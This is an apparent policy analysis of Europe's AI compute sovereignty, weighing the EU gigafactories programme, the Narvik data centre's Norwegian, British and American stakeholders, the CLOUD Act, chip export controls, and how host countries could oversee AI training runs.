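The most thorough criticism of the EU's approach comes from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks impact assessments. The board twice rejected the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act. In January it said that the report had not established why European cloud companies were losing ground, and that its benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". Its second opinion found that the benefits still seemed overestimated, that the costs of switching providers were not fully counted, and that arbitrary assumptions appeared to drive the results. The board approved a third version, submitted at the end of April, but still wanted the totals to include the cost of moving data and software to new providers.

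So the Commission has not shown that European control would pay for itself. Its defenders can answer that independence is a kind of insurance, which people buy without expecting a profit. The board left room for that answer, since it also criticized the first version for saying too little about strategic autonomy. But insurance costs money, and the board complained that governments could not tell from the assessment what they would pay.

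The gigafactories' more immediate problem is funding. Public support could reach €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion of EU money is committed. The other €4 billion the EU might contribute depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034.

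The AI gigafactories are also late. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the competition in February 2026 or later, and it opened at the end of July. The deadline moved from November 12 to December 3. For the medium-sized sites it moved again, to February 4, 2027, because some governments had not finished their budgets and committed their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first gigafactories are unlikely to run before the second half of 2028. Narvik has also been delayed but should be working about a year earlier.

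Demand is harder to judge. Brussels had received no bids when it first extended the deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), but three weeks remained and companies seldom submit bids worth billions of euros early. The 77 earlier proposals are also weak evidence, since they were not binding. A better test will be whether private customers sign contracts for the two-thirds or more of each site that public money does not cover. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions, under the heading "Public money as guaranteed demand", whether the EU's money will buy the sovereignty it promises. If too few European customers sign up, the consortia will have a strong incentive to fill their sites with the same hyperscalers the program was meant to make Europe less dependent on.

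The chips will be largely American in any case. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC aims to reduce this dependence in stages. It expects each site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but only encourages bidders to consider European chips for the second phase.

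## Whether location gives control over AI compute

Both sides want data centers in Europe, but they disagree about how much control that location gives. At Narvik, Norwegian law covers the site and American law covers the tenant, so control depends on what each government and company could do there in practice.

The belief that location brings control is older than the AI boom. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty concerned data crossing borders, by analogy with a state's control of its physical frontiers. The analogy is limited because border checks apply to people and goods, and an engineer in Seattle can start or stop a computing job in Narvik without travelling there.

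### Territory, provider and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They examined nine leading cloud providers that together held about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI compute on their own soil run by domestic cloud companies.

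Norway passes only the territorial test at Narvik, since the owner is British and both the cloud provider and the chips are American. A country that fails a test can still have some power, and each actor at Narvik has a different kind. Hawkins and colleagues think the level that matters most depends on what a government wants.

| Actor | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Inspect the building, demand data through its courts, shut the site | Has no routine say over whom Microsoft serves |
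| Nscale | Stop running the machines | Needs Microsoft's rent to repay its loans |
| Microsoft | Choose whose work runs, refuse a customer | Must obey Norwegian law at the site |
| Nvidia | Delay or withhold new chips | Has little hold over chips already installed |
| US government | Demand data from Microsoft, bar it from serving someone, restrict chip exports | Cannot send inspectors without Norway's consent |

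### Who can demand the data

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting claims over data centers "jurisdictional hooks", and several governments can have them over the same data center. Suppose an Oslo hospital kept its records on Microsoft's machines at Narvik. A Norwegian court could order Microsoft to disclose them because the machines are in Norway, and an American court could do so because Microsoft is American. Which government got its way would depend on its power to enforce the order, Microsoft's cooperation and any agreement between the two states.

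The CLOUD Act, a US law enacted in March 2018, explicitly allows US authorities to require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores that data. They need a warrant or other legal order, so the law does not give them a permanent connection to the machines.

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, the company's representatives tried to reassure the senators about its data protection policy but admitted that it could not oppose an American injunction. The testimony is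 evidence that Microsoft could be legally compelled to hand over data, but not that it has done so. The same legal risk applies to any data Microsoft stores at Narvik.

A European owner would reduce the exposure but not remove it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites *King v. OVH*, in which a provider based in the EU faced a Canadian production order for data it held in the EU. Each country where a company does business has some leverage over it. Nscale has projects in Texas and West Virginia and wants a New York listing, so it would struggle to ignore an American court order even if it had no American tenant.

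Encryption is a better defense for stored data. If the customer holds the only key, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. AI is harder to protect this way because a model normally has to process readable text. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, but the customer has to trust the chip maker's assurance that the hardware is genuine.

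A European company can also run the American software. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which was set up to offer Microsoft's cloud services under French management. An American order to Microsoft does not directly bind Bleu, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's licenses and updates. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products of this kind, from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. No arrangement like Bleu's is known at Narvik.

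### Who can refuse service

Encryption does not help a customer whose provider cuts off service. The best-known European example is Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

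Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC", according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. The company also said it had stayed in contact with the court to keep services running while it disconnected Khan's account, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Microsoft later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct the record of its evidence on the matter. It maintains that the court itself decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

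The dispute is therefore about who made the decision. In both versions, an official in the Netherlands lost an account with an American provider after an American sanction, and being in Europe did not prevent it. The case involved one person's email, so it is weak evidence that the US government would cut off a hospital or a ministry. But such an order would go to the company, and the host country might have no part in it. The US government could forbid Microsoft to serve a sanctioned customer from Narvik while the machines there kept running.

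The United States can also exert control through the chips, because export controls let it require a license before a company ships American technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put Norway among 18 close allies largely exempt from new limits on advanced AI chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. The United States looks unlikely to cut off Norway, a NATO ally, and Nscale is counting on Nvidia's Rubin chips being able to reach Narvik in 2027. But Norway's supply depends on an American policy that can change with each administration. Export controls have less effect after delivery because installed chips keep working, although the site will need spare parts, software updates and, within several years, replacements.

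Nvidia has a commercial version of the same power. It committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing (loans that can turn into shares) that Nscale agreed in September 2026, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Nscale had contracted for about 194,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so Nvidia would be helping to finance its own customer, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out. Nvidia's shares in Nscale will carry no votes, Rijo reports, but when chips are scarce, deciding who gets them first may be worth more than voting rights. Nscale has told investors that Nvidia has no obligation to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". *Nvidia’s Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) likewise cites a Norwegian data center project as a sign of how much say Nvidia retains over deliveries.

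### The host's power to stop the machines

Norway's strongest claim to control is physical access, because its police can enter the data centre with a court order and its authorities can cut the power, while Washington can do neither. Microsoft also could not quickly move the work elsewhere. Cruzes (2026) argues in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that AI work is much less portable than ordinary cloud computing because few sites have enough power and cooling for it.

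But Cruzes also separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. Cutting the power is a very crude form of operational sovereignty. It would stop the work of every customer, including any Norwegian ones, and put the Norwegian state's loan at risk. A government might do it in a grave dispute, but not to get computing time for a research group. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, cheap energy is a real source of leverage, but a country may be able to use it only once before companies take their business elsewhere.

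Seizing the machines could be more useful than switching them off. If American companies cut Norway off, the state could try to take over the campus and run openly available models there, which it could not do with chips rented in Texas. Promoters seldom mention this advantage of having the chips at home. The state would need skilled technicians, working software and a way past the previous users' security, so the campus would be an emergency reserve rather than a normal supply. Outside an emergency, location gives Norway a veto over the site but little say in what runs there.

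### A study of 775 data center projects

Narvik is not unusual in having a foreign company control its chips. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for data center projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024, and found 775 in 123 countries. They located press reports and official announcements with an AI search tool, then checked the entries by hand. Chip counts are rarely published, so they weighted each project by its reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity. These investments totaled $360 billion.

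American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the shares were 27 and 56 percent. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11 percent of total investment. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

The paper behind the 48 percent figure counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service. By that test, Microsoft's cloud service would make Narvik an American-operated site, even though Nscale runs the buildings. The test is a sensible way to identify which companies a government could give orders to, but the 48 percent figure does not measure ownership.

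Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government has some legal claim over. They started from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. They then added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, for a total of about 76 percent. Using the higher share for AI projects raises the total to about 80 percent.

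These totals could be too high or too low. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, and their calculation treats none of it as American. If American companies ran 75 percent of it, as they do of the rest, the world total would be close to 90 percent. But China discloses little about its data centers, and fuller Chinese figures would lower the total. Some of the planned sites may never open, and a dollar buys more capacity in some countries than in others. Synergy's 54 percent describes the big cloud companies' data centers in general rather than AI chips. The data are also two years old and miss most of the recent building boom. The firmer finding is that, where the operator is known, American companies run more than four times as much by value as the host countries' own companies.

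### Where the compute is, and who runs it

Counting sites can make AI compute look more evenly spread than it is. The nine cloud providers that Hawkins and colleagues examined had 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) with AI chips. ITPro gives 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU, so the EU appears level with the two leaders. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The count also leaves out smaller providers and doesn't measure size, so a modest European site counts the same as a huge American one.

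Nscale plans far more capacity in West Virginia than in Narvik. In August 2026 it agreed to supply about 460 MW from its Monarch campus there for around $45 billion, according to Digi.no's *Bloomberg* (2026), which names Anthropic as the customer. Anthropic will use the capacity for six years, partly to run its Claude models. The contract covers twice the power of Narvik's entire first stage. Nscale plans 1,350 MW in Monarch's first phase and possibly more than 8,000 MW eventually, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. Narvik's full 520 MW would be less than half of that first phase. Much of the Monarch capacity is still only planned, and the Anthropic project needs at least $30 billion more, Dina reports.

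Much the same companies are also behind the European and American sites. Nscale has agreed to install more than 66,000 Rubin chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists a further 104,000 chips in Texas, also for Microsoft. The sites in Portugal, Texas and Narvik in Norway share a builder, a main customer and a chip supplier.

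A second Norwegian site, at Tydal in Trøndelag, suggests that Narvik's American customer is part of a pattern. Tydal Data Center announced a contract in August 2026 worth 55 billion kroner over 16 years for 121 MW of AI computing, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). Bitdeer, a Singapore-registered crypto and AI company, bought the data center from Norwegian owners in 2024. Its direct customer is Volta Infrastructure, also of Singapore, whose own customer is a "leading American AI laboratory". Haakon Bryhni, the data center's chairman, said that close cooperation with Nvidia had been important in winning the contract.

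The Tydal contract is worth less than a fifth as much per megawatt per year as Anthropic's in West Virginia, probably because Bitdeer mainly supplies the building and power, while others provide the computers. If so, Norway is hosting the less valuable part of the business. Bryhni expects about 100 jobs and says that the laboratory will serve customers across Europe, including many in Norway. But the agreement forbids Bryhni to name the laboratory, so people in Tydal do not know whose models will run on their hydropower.

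### What more host countries would mean for AI governance

Data centers interest people who want to regulate AI because large models need many chips in one place. The companies that rent out those chips can secure them against theft, keep records of who uses them, verify what AI developers claim about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) traces this list of roles to earlier work by Heim and colleagues. At Narvik, Microsoft is best placed to do most of this because it deals with the customers. Nscale knows which machines are running, and the grid company knows how much power they draw, but neither fact identifies a model.

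The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Narvik site will be big enough to train such models. If each of the 265,000 H100 equivalents projected for its first two buildings managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and all of them worked together, the site could pass the threshold in a little over a day. The Act puts the resulting duties on the model's developer, not on the data center or its host country, and a developer that sells in the EU has them wherever it trained the model. Europe's power over frontier developers therefore comes mostly from its market, which doesn't depend on having chips in Norway.

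Narvik's machines may spend much of their time running finished models instead of training new ones. This is harder to supervise, because a model in use may answer many small automated requests, while a training run is one long job for one large customer. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a highly capable state. A host country would therefore need Microsoft's help to learn much about what happened inside the data center.

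The US government can get that help more easily. Richardson and colleagues argue that American operators may be its most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad after export controls. Orders to an operator can also affect chips that are already installed. Washington could require Microsoft to report large training runs in Norway as well as in Texas. The researchers think it would probably have to negotiate such claims with the host countries, which would give Norway a say. This kind of supervision would be simpler if compute were concentrated in a few companies. But the regulator would be American, and everyone else would have to accept its priorities.

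More host countries could still mean more oversight. Each new host gains the power to inspect a site and close it, and companies would find it harder to play hosts off against one another if several asked for the same records. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country also needs some computing capacity of its own, preferably pooled with other countries', or companies can disregard its rules when they matter most. Brookings (2026) recommends a looser approach called "managed interdependence", in which countries map what they depend on, diversify their suppliers and make it easier to switch between them. Both approaches are more realistic for Norway than building everything itself, but neither would let it see what happens inside the Narvik data centre.

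So far, the new sites have spread data centres across more places without spreading authority over them nearly as much. Norway could change that at modest cost by using its control over the grid to ask for the name of the final user, notice of large training runs and a right to audit the records. A company that needs several hundred megawatts has much more reason to agree to such terms while it is waiting for a grid connection than afterwards.
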